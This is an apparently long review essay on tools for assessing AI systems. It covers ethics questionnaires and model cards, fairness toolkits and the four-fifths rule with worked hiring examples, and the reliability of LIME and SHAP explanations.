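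Two developers of one model disagreed about only two risks, while three developers of another disagreed about 18. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the wording. One person may think a model "has" the risk of toxic language if it could ever produce an insult, while another considers how often it does. The answer on a form can therefore depend on which member of the team fills it in. Having each person answer separately before the group discussion would at least reveal these disagreements.

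The study relies throughout on developers' opinions. Nobody independently tested the four models to find out which risks were real, so the tools' sensitivity, the share of real risks they catch, remains unknown. The final questionnaire named all 24 risks, so some developers may have credited a tool with raising a risk they first thought about while reading the questionnaire. The researchers ran the interviews and wrote the final documents, so a developer working alone with the same template might get much less out of it. A stronger study would use models with known problems and count how many of those problems each team found with and without the tool.

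Silva and colleagues describe another comparison, in which Qiang, Rhim and Moon applied four tools to one AI system that was still in development: the Foresight into AI Ethics Toolkit, the Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, the Ethics and Algorithms Toolkit and an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. They considered the results from the perspectives of an auditor and of the company receiving the documents. Each tool offered a different benefit, but none covered every ethical issue. The results were often unclear and had no standard format.

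This means that an organisation's choice of tool will affect what it learns, but it doesn't show how often the tools agree, because tools with different questions seldom give opposite answers to the same one. If one tool produces a risk level and another a list of privacy concerns, a manager can't tell whether they conflict. To measure agreement, researchers would have to choose a set of specific problems and record whether each tool led its users to notice them, preferably across many systems.

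### What outsiders can learn from the documents

Documents such as model cards and FactSheets are partly for readers who had no role in building the system. An employer considering hiring software could use a model card to find out which groups the developer tested it on. The card is much less useful if the developer wrote only "varied data" in that field, so a count of completed fields is a poor measure of quality. Many language models come with even less documentation. Silva and colleagues complain that developers often release them with only a "technical report" that has little substance on training, architecture or ethical implications.

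Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), interviewed 19 people who work on AI law or in civil society organisations, 16 of them in the United States. Participants first described what they would want from an ideal document, then read real, completed documents such as model cards, datasheets (which describe a dataset) and Meta's system cards.

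They thought that the documents were worth having, but they saw four barriers to using them to protect the public:

- Companies treat the people affected by a system as a secondary audience.
- Companies can choose to document the models they are proud of and leave out the risky ones.
- Everyone may rely too much on transparency to bring about change.
- A long list of warnings can shift responsibility for safe use onto the user.

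The worry about selection is especially important because a better template would not fix it. A perfect model card for a harmless translation model gives no information about the same company's hiring model. Only a rule about which systems need a card could solve this. Cards may also shift responsibility from vendors to users. If a vendor's card advises against using the software "as the sole basis for rejection", the vendor can blame the recruiter for any bad rejection, whether or not the recruiter ever saw the card.

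These are beliefs about what companies do, and Kawakami and colleagues didn't measure how often companies do it. But the participants were well placed to judge whether the documents met their own needs, and meeting those needs is a large part of what such documents are for.

### Reflection and a public record

Defenders of self-assessment can accept most of these criticisms and still think the forms are worthwhile. Filling one in may make developers consider problems they would otherwise have ignored, and the answers leave a record that outsiders can check later.

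The claim about reflection has decent support. In Silva and colleagues' pilot, two of the three developers had already assessed their model's ethics, but they said they had considered only two issues and found others through the tools. The ten respondents in the main study had done no such assessment, so almost any structured discussion would have been an improvement. The benefit may therefore have come from several hours of conversation with an interviewer, which might have helped nearly as much without the tools. Silva and colleagues had no comparison group that could test this.

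Developers also need to reflect while they can still change the system. The pilot developers said that changing a finished model while keeping its performance is often not feasible, and they wanted tools for earlier stages too. The Canadian assessment is better timed because departments first complete it at the start of the design phase, when a bad result can still influence what they build. They complete it again before the system goes into use.

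The public record has already proved useful. Das and colleagues could compare the visa assessment with applicants' accounts only because the immigration department had published it. PSPC's confusion of benefits with risks is visible only in the form's box for explaining the rating, not in the score of 46. Boxes for explanations are probably more useful to outsiders than additional yes-or-no questions. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, an update in June 2025 added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts.

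Outsiders can't always check what a published form says. In the visa assessment, the department said it had documented processes for bias testing and data quality, but Das and colleagues found repeated notes that the materials weren't public. Outsiders can therefore see that the department claims to have tested for bias, but they can't see the results.

Canada's wider register of government AI systems has a similar weakness. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 federal departments and agencies. The entries describe the systems' technical features and intended efficiencies, but systematically leave out how much discretion staff have, what training they need and how they handle uncertain results. Someone whose application went wrong could learn from the register that a system exists, but would find little to help them contest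 its use.

Some promises are easier to check. PSPC gained a point for saying it would publish information on how it tests datasets for bias. Once the system is in use, anyone can check whether PSPC has published that information and therefore whether it deserved the point.

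## Fairness toolkits and what their metrics measure

Two developers who answer the same questionnaire about the same model may well disagree, whereas two who use a fairness toolkit to run the same calculation on the same data should get the same number. That number still depends on which calculation people choose and what data they collect, and a system can do well on one measure of fairness while doing badly on another.

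### What goes in and what comes out

AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn and Aequitas are software packages that work in much the same way. An engineer supplies a table with one row per person, listing the system's prediction ("select" or "reject"), the actual outcome (whether the person was qualified) and a group label such as sex or race. The toolkit counts the people with each combination of these values and returns rates for each group, along with the differences or ratios between groups.

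AI Fairness 360 offers over 70 metrics, as Mim reports in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025). Many of the common ones come from a handful of rates. For hiring software, these are:

- **Selection rate:** the share of a group's applicants whom the system selects.
- **Impact ratio:** a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group.
- **True positive rate:** the share of a group's qualified applicants whom the system selects.
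- **False positive rate:** the share of a group's unqualified applicants whom the system selects.
- **Precision:** the share of the selected applicants who are qualified.

Many toolkits also include corrections meant to shrink the gaps. Mim describes three kinds. Preprocessing changes the training data, inprocessing changes how the model learns, and postprocessing changes a finished model's predictions, for example by moving the cut-off score. Developers were actively maintaining only 20 of the 62 fairness projects that Mim checked.

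### A system that passes and still fails qualified applicants

Suppose hiring software produces these results for two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 36 | 15 |
| Unqualified and selected | 4 | 17 |
| **Selection rate** | 40% | 32% |
| **True positive rate** | 72% | 50% |
| **False positive rate** | 8% | 24% |
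| **Precision** | 90% | 47% |

The impact ratio is 32/40, or 0.80. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline from US employment regulation, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, so this system just passes. Yet a qualified applicant has a 72% chance of selection in Group A and only a 50% chance in Group B. The software is much worse at identifying qualified applicants from Group B, and it reaches the 0.80 ratio by also selecting unqualified applicants from that group.

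A perfect system would select only the qualified applicants, all 50 from Group A and all 30 from Group B, yet it would fail the impact ratio test with a ratio of 0.60.

### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both disproportionately affected Black applicants and employees. The Court held that such requirements can be illegal even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate, a principle lawyers call disparate impact.

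In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include the four-fifths rule. One of the agencies was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination. The EEOC's 1979 *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines describes the rule as a rule of thumb, "not intended as a legal definition", meant to keep the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies.

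A low ratio is therefore the start of an inquiry. In a disparate-impact case, the person complaining must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If the defense succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. The perfect system above would fail the four-fifths test, but its owner should have little trouble defending it at the second step, which a toolkit that computes only the ratio does not cover.

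A high ratio doesn't rule out adverse impact either. In one EEOC example, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, an impact ratio of 0.94. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies would treat the policy as having an adverse impact because the figures come from a large national sample.

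### How one person can flip the verdict

Suppose there are ten applicants in each group and the software selects five from Group A and four from Group B. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.80, which passes. Selecting one fewer person from Group B would have made the ratio 0.60, and selecting one more would have made it 1.00.

False alarms are therefore very common when groups are small. If a system ignored group membership and gave every applicant a 50% chance of selection, one group's selection rate would still fall below four-fifths of the other's about 56% of the time with ten applicants in each group. This would happen about 12% of the time with 100 in each group, and almost never with 1,000.

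The agencies knew about this problem. In another EEOC example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate. The agencies say they would not assume adverse impact from such numbers alone.

A significance test, which calculates how easily chance could produce a gap this large, would prevent many of these false alarms. The agencies decided against relying mainly on such tests because these tests usually fail to detect even large real differences in small samples. The EEOC's (2024) published version of the rule instead allows evidence from a longer period or from similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere. Pooling evidence this way should suit hiring software well, since many employers may use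 the same product.

### From rule of thumb to fairness test

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced how computer scientists turned the four-fifths rule into a general metric. The metric keeps the rule's 80% threshold but omits its exceptions and its restriction to employment and certain federal agencies.

The guidelines divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, but a common version of the metric divides the minority's rate by the majority's. If software selects 40% of the minority and 30% of the majority, the common version gives 1.33 and no warning, while the guidelines' version gives 0.75 for the majority.

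Of the seven toolkits Watkins and colleagues examined in February 2022, six suggested an 80% threshold, including AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas. Aequitas applied it to other metrics too, such as the false positive rate, and an AI Fairness 360 tutorial applied it to medical spending. Fairlearn suggested no threshold. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for one in Fairlearn, failed, and borrowed the 80% from AI Fairness 360. (The toolkits don't even agree about the borderline. The AI Fairness 360 tutorial wants a ratio strictly above 0.80, so the system in the table would fail there.)

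Their criticism seems right about uses outside employment, where nobody has given a reason for choosing 80% rather than 70% or 95%. Kaye and Dixon also found unsuitable measures in AI governance tools, so the problem isn't confined to software packages. Within employment, Watkins and colleagues overstate the point slightly when they call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding. Courts prefer significance tests, but regulators have used the metric to decide where to investigate.

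The rule may soon lose its place in US regulation as well. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that liability for disparate effects alone pushes employers into decisions based on race. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better on a promotion exam and the city had to either use the results and risk liability or discard them and discriminate. This argument also threatens some toolkit corrections, since an engineer who sets different cut-offs by race is making a decision based on race.

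The US Office of Personnel Management has since removed the guidelines from its federal hiring rules. The EEOC projected in its agenda that a final rule in November 2026 would rescind its own version, although the National Law Review noted that the agency had not yet issued one. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) defends disparate-impact law as one of the few existing ways to hold users of automated hiring systems accountable. Experts quoted in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) advise employers to keep analysing adverse impact for now.

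### Why the criteria conflict

Software usually cannot pass every test in the worked example when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified people.

Equal selection rates are the first fairness criterion to fail when one group has a larger share of qualified people. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows this for software that gives qualified people the same average score in both groups, and likewise for unqualified people. The groups' overall averages will then differ, unless qualified and unqualified people have the same average score. This holds even for a perfect system, which is why the one above had a ratio of 0.60.

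Dropping equal selection rates doesn't remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the remaining rates constrain each other. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified. Then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

The true positive rate and p, the share of the group that is qualified, determine how many qualified people the system selects. Precision then determines how many unqualified people it selects. Dividing that number by the total number of unqualified people in the group gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different values of p, their false positive rates have to differ.

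In the example, p/(1 − p) is 1 for Group A and 3/7 for Group B. Suppose the engineers improved the software until both groups had Group A's precision of 90% and true positive rate of 72%. The false positive rate would be 8% in Group A and about 3.4% in Group B. The impact ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.60, so the software would fail a test it had passed before, even though qualified applicants in Group B would be better off.

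*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) sets out two exceptions. Precision and both error rates can match across groups if the base rates are equal or if the system separates the two kinds of people perfectly. Real systems rarely meet either condition exactly, but the closer they come, the smaller the unavoidable gaps can be.

The theorem helped explain a public dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among people who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova found that both claims held in data on 6,150 defendants, where the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white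 defendants. With those base rates, equal precision and equal true positive rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

A toolkit can calculate error rates, but somebody has to decide which errors matter most, and that depends on what happens to people after they are scored. When a high score means a harsher sentence, there is a strong case for worrying about people who scored high but would not have reoffended. If a high score instead gives someone access to a support programme, missing a person who needed help may be worse.

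### What would show that a metric measures fairness

Once someone has chosen an idea of fairness, the validity checks that Jacobs and Wallach list also apply to the fairness metrics. For example, if the idea is that equally qualified applicants should have equal chances, an auditor could use the checks to compare the impact ratio with the gap in true positive rates.

One check on a fairness metric is whether it covers what fairness involves. The impact ratio does badly on this check if fairness should account for qualifications, because it leaves them out. For someone who thinks fairness means an equal share of the jobs, it is right to leave them out, and the gap in true positive rates is the wrong measure because it takes qualifications into account.

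The impact ratio can also change without any change in the software. Suppose the employer advertises more widely, and 30 more unqualified people from Group B apply and are all rejected by the software. Group B's selection rate drops from 32% to 25% and the impact ratio from 0.80 to 0.62, although nobody qualified is worse off. The gap in true positive rates stays at 22 points. The guidelines have an exception for unusual applicant pools that result from special recruiting, but a toolkit can't apply it without information about how the employer recruited.

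Researchers could check a metric against outside evidence by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the sex or race suggested by the applicant's name. They could then see whether systems with worse scores treat the two applications in each pair more unequally. They could also follow rejected applicants to find out how many did well in similar jobs elsewhere.

If a company rewards its engineers for a better impact ratio, they can improve it by selecting unqualified people from Group B at random. Qualified people in Group B would gain little, and managers might conclude that the group performs badly.

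### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

True positive rates look better than impact ratios, but they depend on the column that records who was qualified. Employers usually learn how well people work only after hiring them, so this column may come from old interview scores or managers' ratings, which may be biased.

Suppose Groups A and B each contain 50 qualified people, but biased managers recorded only 25 in Group B as qualified. The software learns from these records. It selects 36 qualified and 4 unqualified people from Group A, as before. From Group B, it selects 18 of the 25 people recorded as qualified, 2 unqualified people, and none of the 25 qualified people the managers overlooked.

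A toolkit would report a true positive rate of 72% and a precision of 90% for both groups, but the real true positive rate in Group B is 36%. The impact ratio, which doesn't use the outcome column, would be 0.50, which would reveal the problem.

COMPAS is a real example of this difficulty. Jacobs and Wallach note that its developers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrest records include some innocent people and leave out many crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and a test that treats those records as accurate will repeat the error.

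### Missing and guessed group labels

Every comparison between groups also requires data on who belongs to which group. Employers often lack this data, and applicants may prefer not to give it. It may become scarcer in the United States because the EEOC (2026) has proposed to stop requiring the workforce reports known as EEO-1 to EEO-6.

An analyst can drop people whose demographic group is unknown, but those people may differ from everyone else. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of a vendor's early-warning system, reports them separately. The true positive rate was 93% for men, 97% for women and 67% for people of unknown gender. The last group had only 42 of about 42,000 people, so its low rate may be due to chance, but if the table had left the group out, readers would have had no reason to check.

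Guessing labels, for instance from first names, introduces its own errors. Suppose a system selects 40% of one group and 30% of another group of the same size, for an impact ratio of 0.75. If the guesses are wrong for a random fifth of each group, the measured rates become 38% and 32%, and the ratio rises to 0.84, which turns a failure into a pass. Random mistakes like these always make the groups look more alike, while mistakes related to the system's decisions could push the ratio either way. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness in generative models, warns that researchers who infer labels in different ways can reach different conclusions about whether a model has improved.

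Correct labels can still be too coarse. If software selects 40 of 100 white men, 50 of 100 white women, 50 of 100 Black men and 30 of 100 Black women, women's selection rate is 0.89 of men's, and Black applicants' rate is 0.89 of white applicants'. But Black women's rate is only 0.60 of white women's. The EEOC guidance doesn't require this last comparison, because it considers a procedure without adverse impact on either sex or any race unlikely to have one on a subgroup. The guidelines also don't apply to discrimination by age or disability, so an employer who checks only what they require learns nothing about disabled applicants.

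### Whether results and corrections are stable

Training a model involves random choices, which engineers control with a starting number called a seed. With the same data and code, different seeds can produce models with different gaps between groups. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) measured this effect in speech models. On its main measure of the gap between ethnic groups, a difference of up to 0.30 between two systems, each trained once, could come from the seed alone. That threshold is based on only six training runs, and the paper presents its estimates as rough. It also estimates that detecting a moderate difference in gaps between accents would take 94 seeds, more than anyone is likely to use.

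The choice of test data adds uncertainty. In an earlier benchmark by the same team, only 5 of 36 comparisons between models on accent, and none of 36 on gender, showed differences larger than chance variation in the test sample could explain. With about eleven times as much labelled data, between 47% and 78% of comparisons did. Many published rankings of "fairer" models may therefore reflect chance.

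Some corrections are stable but achieve little. *Fairness Theatre* ran one correction with 20 seeds and got almost identical results each time. For gender, the results were stable because the correction never changed a prediction. For residency, it changed 706 predictions in every run and left false positive rates of 44% for domestic people and 77% for international people.

The cut-off score can matter more than the seed. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested a method that removes demographic information from what a model learns. On a standard dataset about income, with the balance of the training data deliberately altered, the results were:

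| Model and cut-off | Gap in selection rates | Gap given true outcomes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, default cut-off (0.5) | 0.24 | 0.39 | 84% |
| Corrected model, default cut-off (0.5) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 78% |
| Ordinary model, tuned cut-off (about 0.22) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 78% |
| Corrected model, tuned cut-off (about 0.17) | 0.04 | 0.40 | 69% |

At the default cut-off, the correction appears very successful, with a moderate loss of accuracy. At the tuned cut-offs, it still nearly equalises selection rates, but the gap between groups given true outcomes is larger than without the correction. A company that tested the model at one cut-off and used it at another could widen this gap despite a good test result.

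*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared ordinary training with 13 alternatives on seven image datasets. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, the gap between groups was 6.76 points with ordinary training, and ten of the 13 alternatives had a wider gap. The best alternative reduced the gap to 5.90, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.89, so the improvement is uncertain. The order may differ on other datasets and measures.

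A smaller gap can also come from treating the better-off group worse. In the worked example, an engineer could equalise the true positive rates at 50% by rejecting another 11 qualified people from Group A, without benefiting anyone in Group B. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) is better designed to detect this. It applies each correction 20 times to each of 32 tasks and records both groups' selection and error rates separately, showing which group's rates changed.

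### What a crude metric can still catch

The best defence of the impact ratio is that even a crude measure will find very large disparities. If software gives applicants in one group a 60% chance of being selected and those in another a 30% chance, a check on 100 people from each group will produce a ratio below 0.80 more than 99% of the time. The check requires no outcome data, takes minutes and is hard to dispute. Regulators who oversee thousands of employers have good reason to want something like it, and New York City built its audit law for hiring software around impact ratios.

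This defence works for large gaps in selection rates. If the true chances are 50% and 43%, the same check will raise a warning only about a third of the time. It also can't detect the kind of unfairness in the first table, however many applicants there are, because the selection rates there are close together.

An alarm from a reasonably large sample is therefore a good reason to ask why the rates differ and whether the software's criteria predict success in the job. A pass should carry much less weight unless it comes with the numbers behind it. A buyer can calculate every rate in this section, including any unfavorable ones, if the vendor publishes how many people in each group applied, how many were qualified, how that was decided, and how many qualified and unqualified applicants the software selected from each group.

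## Explanation tools and whether their output can be trusted

A fairness metric can show that hiring software selects fewer women than men, but not which parts of an application cause the difference. Explanation tools are supposed to help identify them. The best known are LIME and SHAP, feature attribution methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a single prediction. The World Privacy Forum has criticised some official AI governance tools for recommending both methods.

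### How LIME and SHAP work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. For a rejected job application, it would work like this:

1. Split the application into parts that a person can recognise, such as words. (For a photograph, the parts are patches of similar pixels.)
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with some of the parts removed at random.
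3. Run the hiring software on every copy and record the scores.
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear formula to the weighted scores, using only a few parts, such as ten words. The coefficients of this formula are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which inputs mattered, and it recovered over 90% of them. They also warned that if a model behaves very irregularly even for inputs close to the application, there may be no linear formula that describes it well.

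*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between one applicant's score and the average score.

Imagine learning the applicant's inputs one at a time. At the start, the best guess of the score is the average. Each new input changes the guess and gets credit for the change. The size of the change depends on which inputs came earlier, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders:

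φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The function v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change from adding input i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The credits add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average.

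Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of dividing the credit that has all three properties they considered desirable. One is that an input's credit shouldn't fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. But the proof takes v, the expected score when some inputs are unknown, as given, and there is more than one way to calculate it.

### Whether a model uses a protected trait

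Suppose all applicants come from two schools, one for boys and one for girls. Input 1 is the school (1 for the boys' school, −1 for the girls') and input 2 is sex (1 for men, −1 for women), so the two inputs are always equal. The software's score equals input 1 and does not depend on input 2. Half the applicants come from each school, so the average score, which serves as the baseline, is 0. An auditor wants to explain why a man from the boys' school, at the point (1, 1), scores 1.

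Interventional SHAP, one standard version, fills in unknown inputs with values from all applicants. If only the man's sex is known, it still treats both schools as possible, and the expected score stays at 0. Conditional SHAP uses values only from applicants who match the known inputs. All men went to the boys' school, so knowing his sex raises the expected score to 1.

| What is known | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, conditional |
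|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| School only | 1 | 1 |
| Sex only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Both versions average each feature's credit over two orders, school first and sex first. If school comes first, it gets all the credit in both versions. If sex comes first, it gets no credit in the interventional version and all of it in the conditional one. The averages are therefore 1 for school and 0 for sex in the interventional version, and 0.5 each in the conditional version, so the model appears to use the applicant's sex only in the conditional version.

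Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used a similar example to argue for the interventional version, because changing input 2 has no effect on the program's output. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warned that in fairness analysis, conditional SHAP could lead people to believe that a model is sensitive to a trait it ignores. They found the problem in a simple model of diabetes progression, where conditional SHAP gave credit to seven of the ten inputs even though those seven had no effect on the predictions. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten inputs got identical credit.

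There is also a case for the conditional version. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas and colleagues argue that interventional SHAP tests the model on combinations of features that never occur, such as a woman from the boys' school. The model's output for such a person may be meaningless. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice between the two versions depends on the application.

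Neither result is enough for an auditor looking for discrimination. A credit of 0 for sex is correct about the formula, but it could falsely reassure someone who doesn't notice that school is a perfect stand-in for sex. A credit of 0.5 reveals the connection, but it might suggest that deleting the sex column would help, when that would change no one's score. Comparing men's and women's average scores would reveal the disparity, since every man scores 1 and every woman −1.

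The choice of version is also easy to overlook. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but one of their shortcuts for computing it assumes that the inputs are independent, which produces the interventional version. The documentation for SHAP's linear-model explainer describes the interventional option as "true to the model" and the other as "true to the data". For models built from decision trees, the default in SHAP since version 0.47 depends on whether the user supplies a background dataset. (In the two-school example, a tree that never used sex would give it no credit either way, but other models' credits can change.)

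### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial according to one method and against it according to another.

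Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders. Agreement was lower for news articles, where in most comparisons fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words had the same rank under both methods. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

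Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things. Suppose a hiring score rises by 2 points for each year of experience. A gradient method, which measures how the score responds to a small change in experience, gives 2 for every applicant. Interventional SHAP gives 2 × (the applicant's years − the average years), so someone with one year less than average gets −2. Both numbers are correct, but a recruiter could misread −2 as meaning that experience counts against applicants.

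People who use these tools seldom have a good way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants often favoured a method because of its theory, because it was published recently, or because its result matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, only two proposed measuring which explanation was more accurate. Choosing by intuition is especially risky in an audit, because an auditor who expects the software to be fair will tend to prefer the explanation that makes it look fair.

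### Explanations of scrambled models

One way to test an explanation method is to erase what the model has learned and see whether the explanations change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced the models' learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until all the weights were random.

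Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same pictures throughout the scrambling of the model. Their output looked much like that of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. With Integrated Gradients, a bird was still recognisable in the picture after much of the scrambling, although the pattern of positive and negative credits had changed completely. People can therefore easily mistake an explanation of a broken model for a sensible explanation.

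These results don't apply to every method. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that a version of SHAP for neural networks responded to scrambling. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the test. A noisy method can do well because its noise changes. Scrambling only the upper layers also leaves some of the network's activity intact, so a good method can do badly. Still, a method whose output stays the same after complete scrambling is hard to defend.

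Work on language models has a similar problem. Researchers split a model's internal activity into thousands of features, have another language model describe each one, and score how well the descriptions predict when each feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for trained models and versions with randomised weights. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a description captures something the model learned.

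### What feature attribution cannot establish

An auditor may want to know whether the software would score an applicant differently if one input were slightly different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better at this than guessing. The theorem covers any method that is complete (its credits add up to the difference between the score and the baseline) and linear (if a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the credit it would get alone). For such a method, any test based only on the credits has, in the worst case:

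sensitivity ≤ false alarm rate

SHAP credits reveal little about how a model's score would change if an input changed. For example, a model might have one input, years of experience, and an average score of 50. An applicant with seven years scores 60, so the SHAP credit is +10, the difference from the average. An eighth year might raise the score to 62, or lower it to 55 if the model marks down overqualified people. The applicant's credit is +10 in both cases, as long as the average stays at 50.

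This result is about the worst case, and it requires a model flexible enough to behave either way, as most neural networks are. It doesn't apply to linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not on images.

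They recommend instead changing the input and running the model again, many times. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A computer can often do this quickly, but the auditor needs access to the model. In the two-school example, the auditor would have to change both the school and the sex, since changing sex alone would have no effect.

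*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input as the most important. An input is irrelevant here if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that would guarantee the prediction. The proof constructs examples but doesn't show how common they are in real models.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, a ranking of their importance can't always be complete, faithful to the model, and unchanged by retraining. Suppose engineers retrain the hiring software, and the old and new versions are equally accurate, but one relies more on school and the other on sex. A ranking that is faithful to each version has to change between them. Calling the two inputs tied would avoid the change, but the ranking would no longer be complete. An auditor's ranking may therefore be out of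 date after routine retraining, even if the software's accuracy hasn't changed.

### Whether explanations help people find faults

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, then the same predictions with LIME explanations. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

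This is good evidence that an explanation can expose an obvious fault, although no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The students also already knew that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, whereas a recruiter who sees that a model relies on an applicant's school may not know whether that is reasonable.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) studied 3,735 interactions between people and AI in high-stakes settings and found that Shapley explanations consistently made analysts more confident without improving their performance. Kaur and colleagues had earlier found that data scientists also over-trusted such tools. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, since explanations have reduced over-reliance on AI in some studies. An accurate explanation helps only if its reader understands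 it, so a method can pass every technical test and still not help an auditor.

### Debugging a model and certifying it

The strongest argument for these tools is that they help developers debug models. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that sorted messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was 94% accurate on test data from the same source as its training data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. On web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57%. People with no training in machine learning then used the explanations to choose words to delete, and the retrained models did much better on the web pages. Each round of deletions took a person less than four minutes on average.

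A developer can easily check each suggestion from an explanation method, so the method can be useful even if it is often wrong. If LIME highlights "Posting", the developer can remove the word and run the model again, so a false lead takes only a few minutes to rule out. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) likewise treats explanations as signals to use alongside other forms of debugging and validation.

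Certifying a system to outsiders is much harder. It usually means claiming that the system doesn't have some problem, such as discrimination by sex. An explanation that gives sex little credit for a decision can't establish that. The vendor may also choose the method, the settings and the applicants whose explanations an outsider sees. Krishna and colleagues note that people can manipulate explanations to make a biased model look fair.

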